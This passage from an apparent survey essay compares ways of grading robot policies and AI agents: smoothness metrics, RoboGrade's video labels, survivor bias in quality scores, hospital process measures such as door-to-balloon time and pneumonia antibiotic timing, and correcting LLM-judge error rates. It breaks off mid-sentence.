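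*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested whether smoothness goes with success in 3,900 machine-generated attempts to move a can. Each attempt was 150 steps long, and 18% succeeded. When a success was compared with a failure, the success was smoother 71% of the time as measured by jerk. The figure was 45%, about the same as guessing, for spectral arc length, which measures smoothness from the mix of fast and slow changes in speed. It was only 38% for a third measure, the distance between the hand's path and a smoothed copy of it. Many failing arms hovered near the can, and hovering stays close to a smooth curve, whereas reaching down to grasp something does not.

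On human demonstrations, spectral arc length distinguished better operators from worse ones 95% of the time, but the demonstration's duration alone did so 96% of the time, because worse operators took longer. *KineBench* (2026) describes spectral arc length as widely validated in clinics and robotics and more robust than jerk. Researchers developed it to assess patients' reaching movements, and a measure that works in one setting has to be tested again in another, as with surrogate measures in medicine.

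Bassi then trained policies on the half of the attempts that each measure rated best. With one type of policy, choosing by distance from the smoothed path gave a success rate of 24%, compared with 36% for a random half. Choosing by jerk made no clear difference. With a second type, choosing by jerk raised success from 12% to 21%. Jerk can help select training data for some policies, but a policy with less jerk won't necessarily do better work.

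How well objects line up may matter more than how smoothly the arm moves. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) used 30 simulated expert demonstrations per task to learn which positions and angles stay nearly constant, such as the angle of a peg as it enters a hole. Their score penalises departures from these. They trained one real-robot policy on the 100 best-scoring of 180 demonstrations and another on 100 chosen at random. The first succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on each of two tasks, while the second succeeded in 5 of 10 on one task and 6 of 10 on the other. This is promising, but each result comes from one training run and ten attempts.

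The other evidence for smooth motion mostly concerns people's preferences. When 15 people rated recordings of successful attempts, Genua and colleagues found only a weak overall correlation between low jerk and high ratings (0.33). The correlation was stronger for closing a drawer (0.54) but reversed for inserting a peg (−0.55), where the raters preferred precise attempts to smooth ones. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) justifies its jerk score partly on the grounds that people naturally move with little jerk, but on all eight of Wang and colleagues' tasks, ACT moved with less jerk than the human demonstrations it was trained on.

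*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) treats speed, smoothness and path length as adjustable settings. This seems sensible where nobody has shown that one setting is best for every job.

### The case for a rough but reliable arm

The valve task is the clearest case against putting smoothness first. ACT moved more smoothly than π0.5 (jerk of 1.0 against 3.0 m/s³) but turned the valve in only 36% of attempts, compared with 72% for π0.5. Both policies hit their surroundings about equally often, so a factory that needs valves turned would almost certainly choose π0.5.

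If each failure costs $2 of a worker's time, then over 100 attempts π0.5's 28 failures would cost $56 and ACT's 64 failures would cost $128. π0.5, the rougher policy, would have to cause over 72 cents more wear per attempt than ACT for ACT to be cheaper.

The answer could change for a robot that carries hot soup or works beside people, because a spill or a hard knock is a bad result in itself, whatever the arm's average jerk. An evaluator could measure how much soup spills or the force of each contact, and fail any attempt that exceeds a limit. To test whether jerk increases wear, a company with many identical arms could limit the jerk on a random half of them, then compare repairs and completed jobs between the two groups after a few months.

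## Grading robot performance from recordings

A simulator records where every object is and how hard the arm touches it. A real robot usually records only its own movements and camera footage. The movement log can show how abruptly the arm moved, but not whether it knocked over a cup. Ji, Liu and colleagues note in *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that measures of execution quality typically rely on object positions, contact forces or joint torques, which evaluators often can't get outside simulation. Researchers have therefore tried to grade real attempts from video, sometimes together with the movement log.

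### How RoboGrade labels a video

Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGrade*, gathered 2,301 videos from 23 sources, covering 15 types of robot. The sources disagreed about what counts as success. One flagged an error whenever the robot dropped something, even if it went on to finish the task. Another could count a goal as reached even if the robot later undid it. The researchers therefore relabelled all the videos by the same rules:

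- completion: whether the robot had met the goal at the end of the video
- progress: the share of a checklist of subtasks that the robot achieved
- harm: none, minor (such as dropping an object within reach without breaking it) or severe (such as damage or a large spill)
- retries: how many times the robot started a step again
- recoverability: whether a robot that failed could still have finished without help

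By these labels, 58% of the attempts succeeded, and 38.9% of the successes involved harm, a retry or both. The robot could still have finished the task in 90.7% of the failures. These figures describe the collection rather than robots in general, because several of the sources focus on failures.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, drafted the labels and could request close-ups or extra frames. It labeled completion and the checklist separately to expose contradictions between them. People then reviewed 756 videos where the model's labels were uncertain, its answers conflicted, or a label did not match the source. The reviewed completion label differed from the draft in about 27% of these videos, and the harm label differed in about 18%.

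Reviewers also checked a random sample of 400 of the other videos and left all the labels unchanged in 90% of them. Nobody checked the remaining 1,145. If those have errors at the same rate as the sample, about 115 have at least one wrong label, or 5% of the collection. The true number could be higher, because the reviewers could see the model's labels and may have accepted some wrong ones.

### A score out of five

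Navasardyan and colleagues combine the labels into one score:

score = base − harm penalty − retry penalty − penalty for an unrecoverable failure

The base score is 5 for a completed task and 4 × progress for an incomplete one. Minor harm lowers the score by 0.5 and severe harm by 2. One or two retries lower it by 0.5, and three or more by 1. An unrecoverable failure lowers it by another 1. The score can't fall below 1 if the robot achieved any subtask.

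In one task, the robot has to pick up and place three rings. If it drops the last ring on the table, picks it up again and finishes, it scores 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4. If it leaves the ring on the table, it has achieved five of the six subtasks and scores 4 × 5/6 − 0.5, or about 2.8. If the ring falls out of reach, the penalties for severe harm and an unrecoverable failure reduce the score to 0.33, so the robot receives the minimum score of 1.

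Like "diabetes or death" in the DREAM trial, this score is a composite and can give different results the same number. A robot that puts a remote control in a drawer but leaves the drawer open scores 3, and so does one that closes the drawer but breaks the remote. Most people would prefer the first result, since they could close the drawer themselves. Navasardyan and colleagues also release the separate labels, so an evaluator can look at harm on its own or change the weights.

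### Does the score match what people think?

Two people who had not helped set the weights compared 200 pairs of attempts at the same task. They agreed with each other on 88% of the pairs and, on average, with the score on 80%.

The composite score separates successes from failures better than it ranks attempts within either group. A reviewer ranked 10 to 15 attempts at each of three tasks, and the score's average correlation with these rankings was 0.86. Among successes alone it was 0.50, while counting retries reached 0.78. Among failures it was 0.34, while progress alone reached 0.45. This is limited evidence, from one reviewer and three tasks, but it gives little reason to prefer the composite score to its parts.

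In a more encouraging training experiment, Navasardyan and colleagues trained one simulated policy on the highest-scoring attempts and another on the same amount of data from successes chosen without regard to score. The first succeeded in 95.9% of new attempts and caused harm in 31.9%, compared with 91.4% and 40.1% for the second. With about four times as much data, the gaps shrank to 1.0 percentage point in success and 2.1 in harm. Reducing harm is a benefit in itself, beyond improving the score. But the researchers calculated the scores from the simulator's records, so the experiment supports the scoring rule but not the labelling of videos.

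Labelling videos is still hard for models. Of eleven models tested on reproducing RoboGrade's labels, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, giving exactly the right score on 58.0% of the videos. It recognised completed tasks well but identified only about a third of the cases of severe harm. The 58.0% isn't comparable with the 88% agreement between people, because they only had to choose the better of two videos.

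### Other ideas of quality

In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts grade attempts from 1 to 10 on completion, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. The experts did not consider which policy made each attempt. Each expert's grades correlated with those of the other nine at 0.91 on average.

Success alone had a correlation of only 0.53 with the experts' grades. A yes-or-no label could have reached about 0.84 on their ten-point scale if every success had outranked every failure. A formula combining success, motion, collisions and time reached 0.78 with hand-picked weights, and 0.90 after Liu and colleagues tuned the weights to expert rankings. They also trained a model to predict the grades from video and a summary of joint movements, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' grades.

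The experts followed written criteria that favoured smooth, quick attempts. Their agreement shows that they applied the criteria similarly, but it doesn't show that smooth attempts are more useful.

*Shades of Success*, by contrast, defines quality by how well objects line up. To score a real arm, Genua and colleagues estimated the objects' positions from camera images. Of 360 human-controlled demonstrations that had looked successful, 13 scored zero because the cube or can had ended up slightly out of place. The method works only for rigid objects, and it penalises a good approach if the expert demonstrations didn't include it.

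*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators decide what quality means. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two policies one after the other, without knowing which was which. They gave each policy a progress score and said which they preferred. Evaluators regularly preferred one policy even when both got the same progress score, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently.

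Atreya and colleagues turned 612 such comparisons into a ranking of seven policies. The ranking matched the policies' average progress in 4,284 attempts better than a conventional evaluation on fixed tasks did. This result can't show whether preferences capture anything useful beyond progress, because progress was the standard.

| | What the grader uses | What counts as quality |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGrade | Video | Finishing with little harm and few retries |
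| Eval-Actions | Video and joint movements | Finishing smoothly and quickly without visible collisions |
| Shades of Success | Object positions | Keeping objects within limits learned from experts |
| RoboArena | Two attempts, one after the other | Whatever the evaluator prefers |
| PRM-as-a-Judge | Video | Steady progress towards the goal |

These definitions can conflict. A slow but careful attempt could get full marks from RoboGrade, which doesn't measure time, but a mediocre grade in Eval-Actions. When RoboArena's evaluators considered two successes equally good, RoboGrade's scores agreed only 35% of the time, mostly because it deducted points for retries and minor harm. When the evaluators preferred one of two successes with equal progress, RoboGrade's penalties raised agreement from 20% to 70%.

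People also find it harder to agree about successes. In a study by Genua and colleagues, fifteen people rated 105 simulated attempts. The reliability of a single person's rating was 0.82 (where 1 is perfect) for all the attempts but 0.58 for the 81 successes.

### Measuring progress frame by frame

PRM-as-a-Judge gets its name from process reward models, which estimate how close a task is to completion. Researchers developed them to give robots feedback during training. Ji and colleagues instead run one on the video of a finished attempt, which gives a curve of progress between 0 and 1. From this they calculate several scores, including which milestones (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) the robot reached and how much of the time it was stalled. Two others measure efficiency and regression:

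efficiency = final progress × (final progress − starting progress) ÷ total distance the curve moves up and down

regression = average distance below the best progress so far

Suppose the readings are 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. The curve moves 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.4, so efficiency is 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.71. Only the third reading is below an earlier one, by 0.2, so regression is 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04. An attempt that rose from 0 to 1 without falling would have an efficiency of 1 and a regression of 0.

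Milestones can distinguish between policies that nearly always fail. On a simulated block-sorting task, π0 finished 8% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT finished 0%, but π0 got three-quarters of the way in 40% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 6%.

The scores depend on how accurately the model interprets the video. The model Ji and colleagues chose distinguished progress from regression in 83% of paired images, compared with 50% for guessing. In a later and larger test, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model recognised 92% of forward movement but only 50% of backward movement. The regression score may therefore make a clumsy policy look steadier than it is.

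Ji and colleagues also compared the quality of successful attempts alone. On a task in which one arm hands a microphone to the other, Diffusion Policy had the lowest completion rate of five policies, at 44%, but its successes were the most efficient. They averaged 94.9 out of 100 for efficiency, compared with 88.4 for π0, which completed 98% of its attempts, and 84.5 for RDT, which completed all of them.

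Ji and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy works well when nothing goes wrong but recovers poorly from mistakes. It may also have succeeded only from the easier starting positions.

The newer version combines efficiency, regression and stalling into a "success quality score", again calculated only for successful attempts. In tests on real robots, GR00T-N1.7 had the highest score (91.7) and π0.5 had the lowest of any policy that succeeded at all (82.1). But π0.5 had by far the highest success rate, 17.1%, while GR00T-N1.7's was 0.63%, or one success in 160 attempts. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* leaves the quality score out of its chart of real-robot results because most policies had too few successes. In Genua and colleagues' study, the score had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's ratings of successful attempts.

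### How a better policy can look worse

More successes would make the averages more precise but would not make them comparable. Suppose two policies each try 60 arrangements of objects, 20 easy and 40 hard:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy layouts | succeeds, quality 0.9 | succeeds, quality 0.9 |
| 40 hard layouts | fails | succeeds, quality 0.6 |
| Average quality of successes | 0.9 | 0.7 |

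Y's average is (20 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) ÷ 60 = 0.7. Y does as well as X on every easy layout and also manages the hard ones, which X couldn't do at all. Y looks worse because its average includes the hard layouts.

Counting every failure as zero ranks the two policies correctly, with X at 0.3 and Y at 0.7. But a third policy that succeeded on all 60 layouts with a quality of 0.3 would tie with X, even though X usually fails and does careful work when it succeeds. Choosing zero also involves a judgement about how much worse it is to fail than to do the job badly.

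### Quality of life among survivors

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they measure quality of life in a trial where some patients die. A treatment that keeps very ill people alive may lower the average quality of life among treated survivors. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups comparable only at the start of the trial.

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, illustrates this with a deliberately extreme example. It divides patients by what would happen to them with and without treatment:

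| Type of patient | Share | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Lives only if treated | 40% | 600 | dies |
| Lives only if untreated | 20% | dies | 800 |
| Dies either way | 20% | dies | dies |

The survivors' averages are:

treated: (20 × 900 + 40 × 600) ÷ 60 = 700

untreated: (20 × 700 + 20 × 800) ÷ 40 = 750

The treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% and adds 200 points to quality of life for patients who would live either way, yet it seems to lower quality of life by 50 points.

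The remedy is to compare quality of life only among patients who would survive under both treatments. This is an example of principal stratification, which groups people by what would happen to them under each treatment instead of by what did happen. Rubin objects to scoring death as zero because it mixes a fact about the treatment with a value judgement about death, on which patients may differ. Scoring failure as zero is awkward for much the same reason.

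Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can identify the patients who would live either way. Researchers have to rely on assumptions to estimate the effect on these patients. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, for example, assumes that treatment never reduces survival, so everyone who survives without treatment would also survive with it. That is plausible for the remote-care service in that trial, but it would be wrong in Rubin's example, where treatment kills a fifth of the patients.

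Comparing all survivors can be reasonable if the treatments don't affect survival. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* discusses SCORAD, a trial of treatments that were not meant to prolong life, which found no significant difference in survival. The paper notes that the alternative methods also rest on untestable assumptions, and recommends checking how much the results change under different assumptions.

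### Comparing attempts where both policies succeed

Robot researchers can get much closer to the comparison doctors want, because they can test both policies on the same layout. In the example above, they would compare X and Y on the 20 easy layouts, where both score 0.9, and report separately that Y also succeeded on 40 others. RoboArena's evaluators already match the starting conditions within each pair of attempts, so they could calculate quality from the pairs in which both policies succeeded.

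Matching the layouts doesn't remove all the bias if luck also affects the result. Suppose the object slips in half of all attempts under either policy. X fails whenever this happens, so its successes never include a slip, and they score 0.9. Y recovers and finishes, but it scores 0.5 on those attempts and 0.9 on the rest, so its successes average 0.7. Y looks worse even among pairs in which both succeed, because half of its attempts in those pairs include a slip and none of X's do. This could have happened with Diffusion Policy and the microphone, if Ji and colleagues are right that the policy recovers poorly.

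In a simulator, researchers could make the object slip at the same moment for both policies. On a real arm, they could nudge the object, though less precisely. Repeating each layout many times would show how often each policy succeeds on that layout, but not which of Y's successes X would have matched.

The shared layouts also tend to be the easy ones. A company whose robots will mostly face hard layouts needs to know about Y's 0.6 and whether work of that quality is usable. A policy that rarely succeeds also leaves almost nothing to compare. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded only once, so its success could be matched with at most one by π0.5, which is far too little to tell which policy handles objects better.

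## Hospital care measured by treatment speed

Since 2004, US hospitals have published scores showing how often they follow recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to patients who arrive with a heart attack. These are process measures, like a score for whether a coding agent tests its edits. Hospitals also record who dies, so researchers can check whether hospitals with better scores have lower death rates.

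### Why hospitals don't rely on death rates

Shahian, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Association of National Hospital Quality Measure adherence with long-term mortality and readmissions*, prefer in principle to measure outcomes, because a death rate reflects everything a hospital does, including things nobody thought to measure. But many hospitals have too few patients with a given condition, and too few deaths among them, to calculate a precise rate. The rate also depends on how ill patients were when they arrived, and statistical adjustments for this are imperfect. With chronic diseases, many deaths occur long after the patient has gone home.

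Suppose 5% of heart-attack patients die at one hospital and 6% at another, entirely because the first gives better care. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about:

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 8,100 patients per hospital

At 200 patients a year, that would take 40 years. If the first hospital gives aspirin to 90% of its patients and the second to 80%, the same formula gives a sample size of only 196 patients per hospital, or about a year of records.

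Mant and Hicks made a calculation of this kind for heart attacks in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, using the measured effects of real treatments. The editorial *Assessing the quality of care* summarises their finding that death rates are insensitive to quite wide differences in care, even under ideal conditions. But Mant and Hicks considered only treatments that had been shown to save lives. Without evidence that a treatment works, a process measure can quickly and precisely detect a difference between hospitals that may not matter to patients.

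### Door-to-balloon time

In one serious kind of heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. Doctors can restore the flow by threading a small balloon into the artery and inflating it. Door-to-balloon time is the number of minutes from the patient's arrival at the hospital to the balloon's inflation. Earlier studies had found that patients with shorter times were more likely to survive, and US guidelines set a goal of 90 minutes or less.

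Menees, Peterson and colleagues (2013), in *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality among Patients Undergoing Primary PCI*, checked whether deaths had fallen as hospitals got faster. They used a national registry with 96,738 of these patients at 515 hospitals. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013) gives the results for the first and last years:

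| | July 2005 – June 2006 | July 2008 – June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Median door-to-balloon time | 83 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Patients treated within 90 minutes | 59.7% | 83.1% |
| Deaths in hospital | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Deaths in hospital, adjusted for patients' risk | 5.0% | 4.7% |

Neither change in the death rate was statistically significant. Menees and colleagues suggested that further efforts to cut the time might not save lives, partly because damage to the heart muscle begins well before the patient reaches the hospital. If a patient waits two hours before arriving, cutting the hospital's part of the delay from 83 minutes to 67 shortens the total by only 8%. The college's president replied that survival was not the only aim, since faster treatment also preserves heart muscle and quality of life.

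In November 2014, *The Lancet* published a second study of the same registry, led by the cardiologist Brahmajee Nallamothu. It covered 150,116 procedures at 423 hospitals from 2005 to 2011. According to the American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows Risk of Mortality Increasing For Primary PCI* (2014), the median time to treatment fell from 86 to 63 minutes, while the risk-adjusted in-hospital death rate rose from 4.7% to 5.3%. Among patients aged 65 or over, the adjusted six-month death rate rose from 12.9% to 14.4%.

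Nallamothu's team also compared individual patients and found that shorter times were consistently associated with lower mortality. Each 10-minute reduction was associated with 8% lower odds of dying in hospital. If that link is causal, the 16-minute reduction in the 2013 study should have cut the adjusted death rate from 5.0% to about 4.4%, but the rate fell only to 4.7%. With roughly 24,000 patients a year, the margin of error on the change is about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the 2013 result is as consistent with the expected benefit as with no benefit.

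Chance is a weaker explanation for the longer series. Treating patients 23 minutes faster should have lowered the death rate from 4.7% to about 3.9%, but the rate rose.

### How shorter times can save lives while the death rate stays flat

Nallamothu's explanation is that the patients changed. In an interview in *Resolving the Questions About Door-to-Balloon Times* (Ryan, 2014), he estimated that the share of these heart-attack patients who have the balloon procedure instead of clot-dissolving drugs had doubled in a decade. Faster care may also have let doctors perform the procedure on very ill people who would once have died before it could start. The number of patients having the procedure at the hospitals in the study grew by 55%.

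An invented example shows how this could work:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Door-to-balloon time | 90 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Deaths among less ill patients | 36 of 900 (4%) | 36 of 1,200 (3%) |
| Deaths among very ill patients | 14 of 100 (14%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |
| Deaths among all patients | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 80 of 1,600 (5%) |

Both the less ill and the very ill were less likely to die in the later year, but the overall death rate stayed the same because a quarter of the patients were very ill, up from a tenth. If treatment had stayed slow, 4% of the less ill and 14% of the very ill would have died, a total of 104 people. Faster treatment saved 24 lives, which nobody could tell from the two overall rates. Epidemiologists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the assumption that a relationship between group averages also holds for individuals.

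This account is plausible, but the registry data don't prove it. Nallamothu's team adjusted the death rates for the patient differences that hospitals recorded, so the account holds only if the later patients were sicker in ways that hospitals didn't record. The study's senior author, Harlan Krumholz, had also led the campaign to shorten door-to-balloon times, so he had a stake in the answer.

Unrecorded illness also complicates the link between individual patients' treatment times and deaths. The review *The Irreversible March of Time* lists patient instability among the causes of delay, and unstable patients are presumably more likely to die however quickly doctors treat them. *Re-examining the effect of door-to-balloon delay on STEMI outcomes* examined this problem in 4,343 patients at six Australian hospitals. After the researchers balanced the recorded differences between patients, those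 who waited more than 90 minutes had 2.8 more deaths in hospital per 100 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.6). When the researchers tried to allow for unrecorded differences too, the estimate was 20.7 more deaths per 100 (−2.6 to 44.0). This estimate still points towards harm from delay but is too imprecise to show how much.

National trends can make a process measure look more useful than it is, as easily as they can make it look less useful. In South Korea, the median treatment time fell from 72 minutes in 2008 to 60 in 2018, and *The Korea Acute Myocardial Infarction Registry* reports a relative fall of about 39% in one-year mortality. The review attributes part of this fall to patients arriving earlier and with milder heart attacks, and to more sensitive blood tests that detect smaller heart attacks.

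Developers could misread an AI agent's record in the same way. If users give a better coding agent harder bugs, its overall success rate may stay the same even though it has improved on every kind of bug.

### Heart-failure scores that did not predict survival

The evidence is weaker for heart failure, a chronic condition in which the heart pumps poorly. *Process of care performance measures and long-term outcomes* compared hospitals' scores for following recommended steps with what happened to 22,750 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The steps included testing how well the heart pumps, prescribing certain drugs, giving instructions for care at home and advising smokers to quit.

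Within a year, 33% of the patients had died and 40% had returned to hospital with heart or circulation problems. Medicare's combined score did not predict either outcome. The hazard ratio, where 1 means no link, was 1.00 for death (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.03) and 1.01 for readmission (0.99 to 1.04). The intervals are narrow, so the study did not miss a large effect for lack of patients.

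Hospitals that prescribed beta blockers more often when patients went home had lower mortality, with a hazard ratio of 0.94 (0.90 to 0.98), but Medicare did not score this step. Shahian and colleagues explain that it was left out because of concern about giving beta blockers to unstable patients in hospital. This was a sensible reason, but it meant that the official score lacked the only step that the study linked to survival.

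Shahian and colleagues studied individual patients at Massachusetts General Hospital between 2004 and 2007. Heart-failure patients who should have received an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug, but didn't, had higher long-term mortality. The results were odd, though, when the researchers combined all the recommended steps. Patients who received between half and nearly all of the recommended care returned to hospital within a year more often than those who received all of it, but patients who received less than half did not return more often.

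A combined score can therefore hide a useful step among others that make little difference. An evaluator who adds up ten signs of careful work by an agent takes the same risk.

The heart-attack score did better at the same hospital, but it was useful only for identifying very poor care. Patients who received less than half of the recommended care had clearly worse survival, while those who received at least half did about as well as those who received all of it.

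### Antibiotics within four hours

Pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, is harder to recognise than a target for treating it might suggest, because heart failure and blood clots can cause similar symptoms. The case for speed came from a study of nearly 14,000 Medicare patients with pneumonia. Today's Hospitalist's *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia* reports that, among those who had not already had antibiotics, 11.6% of patients treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of the rest. Four hours became a recommended limit, and hospitals published how often they met it:

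score = pneumonia patients given antibiotics within four hours ÷ all pneumonia patients

The score counted only patients who still had a pneumonia diagnosis when they left hospital. Giving antibiotics to someone who turned out to have heart failure therefore didn't affect the score, but waiting five hours to confirm a case of pneumonia lowered it. A hospital could get the best score by quickly giving antibiotics to everyone with a suspicious cough.

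Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in the first half of 2003, before the four-hour guideline, and the first half of 2005:

| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 199 | 319 |
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
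| Had pneumonia as their final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |

The number of patients who turned out to have something else therefore rose from about 48 to about 131. Mortality did not change significantly. The hospital improved on the measure, but much of its additional treatment went to people who didn't need it.

*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) examines what happened when the target for giving antibiotics dropped from eight hours to four. The average wait hardly changed, from 167 minutes to 158. But the share of cases in which the emergency doctor's diagnosis agreed with the discharging doctor's fell from 74.5% to 66.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. American Medical News (2008) reports that researchers linked antibiotic overuse under the target to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection,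 at a small rural hospital.

These studies come from individual hospitals, and a national study found little sign of the same problem. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with breathing symptoms. Pneumonia diagnoses went from 10% of visits before public reporting began to 11% afterwards, and antibiotic use went from 34% to 35%. Hospitals with higher scores mainly had shorter waits for all their patients, which is a real improvement.

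The national survey did not record whether the diagnoses were right. It also could not identify hospitals whose pay depended on the score, the kind of incentive that concerned Kanwar and colleagues. An earlier study of hospitals in a pay-for-performance scheme had found that those with higher scores more often gave antibiotics for the wrong conditions. The target probably did harm in some places, but not enough to show up nationally.

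The target was also based on evidence from the wrong group of patients. The Medicare study compared patients known to have pneumonia, but emergency doctors had to act before they knew who had it. Robert Wachter, writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine, says that findings from patients with a diagnosis may not hold for patients without one. Even if early antibiotics help people with pneumonia, a rule that makes doctors treat more people without it has a smaller average benefit than the study would suggest.

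The organizations responsible for the measure later extended the limit to six hours and excluded cases with an uncertain diagnosis. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit and recommended only that patients get their first dose in the emergency department.

Hospitals can now also measure the opposite mistake. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (Gupta et al., 2024) uses an officially endorsed measure that counts patients who received antibiotics for pneumonia despite having fewer than two signs or symptoms of it, or no sign of it on a chest scan. Of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia at 48 Michigan hospitals, 12% met this definition, and 88% of those received a full course of antibiotics. A hospital that raised its speed score by giving antibiotics to every patient with a cough would do badly on this measure.

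## Language models as judges of agent behaviour

Many process measures for agents require reading the trajectory, and a long one can run to a million tokens. Evaluators therefore often use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes affect the score, so evaluators need to know how often it misses violations and how often it reports ones that didn't happen.

### From a question to a label

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, such as whether the agent gave in to a pushy customer, and reading some transcripts to see what might confuse the answer. The evaluator then turns the question into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding each case. Under their rubric for this question, the judge finds the rule that applies, then checks whether the customer pressed for an exception and whether the agent then broke the rule to satisfy the customer. A forbidden refund doesn't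 count as giving in if the customer never asked for it.

The judge also needs the full context, including the agent's instructions, which establish whether a shortcut was forbidden. It returns a label for each trajectory, usually with a short explanation that cites the evidence. Finally, people label some trajectories that the evaluator did not use to write the rubric, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's. These trajectories need to be new because a rubric revised until it handles thirty transcripts correctly will look better on those thirty than on others.

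How accurate the judge has to be depends on its purpose. If the evaluator is looking for deleted databases, the judge mainly has to avoid missing real cases, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. To compare how often two agents break the rules, the evaluator needs to know both how often the judge misses violations and how often it raises false alarms.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

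Three figures describe a judge that looks for violations:

- sensitivity, or recall: the share of real violations that it flags
- specificity: the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged
- precision: the share of its flags that are right

The best model at labelling RoboGrade's robot videos, for instance, had a sensitivity of only about a third for severe harm.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of its runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In an average 100 runs:

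| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| No violation | 4.75 | 90.25 | 95 |
| Total | 9.25 | 90.75 | 100 |

Only 4.5 of the 9.25 flags are correct, a precision of 49%. Precision is low because there are nineteen clean runs for every violation, so even a small error rate on clean runs produces many false flags. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of runs, compared with 94.75% for this judge.

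Precision also depends on how often the agent breaks a rule. If another agent did so in half of its runs, the same judge would correctly flag 45 of every 100 runs and wrongly flag 2.5, for a precision of about 95%.

An evaluator who took the flags at face value would report violations in 9.25% of runs, nearly twice the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a correction from the two ways a flag can arise:

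flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models and adds confidence intervals.

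The correction recovers the rate but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. It is also sensitive to errors in its inputs when violations are rare. If the evaluator had estimated specificity at 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would have been 2.7% instead of 5%. Estimating specificity to within two percentage points requires about 460 runs that people have labelled clean.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting the flagged rate for the judge's errors becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small, as it is for a weak judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

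### When the judge reads one agent better than another

A judge with a known error rate can still rank two agents wrongly if its errors are more common on one of them. In this invented example, the judge never flags a clean run:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 20% | 25% |
| Share of violations caught | 90% | 60% |
| Flagged rate | 18% | 15% |

Agent B breaks more rules but looks safer, perhaps because it describes what it did less clearly. Dividing each flagged rate by the judge's sensitivity for that agent recovers the true violation rates, 20% for Agent A and 25% for Agent B. Using the average sensitivity of 75% for both gives 24% and 20%, still in the wrong order. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, an evaluator who reuses one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

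Schultzberg shows how small the difference in accuracy can be. The judge in this case marks successes, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A team releases a new version of its support agent that raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, it would show a gain of 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction. If its sensitivity is 87% on the new version, the marks come out as:

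old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The improvement now looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Running more tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. To correct the comparison, the team needs people to label samples from both versions.

Something similar happened in a real evaluation. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents and had six experts label them. These are the success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites:

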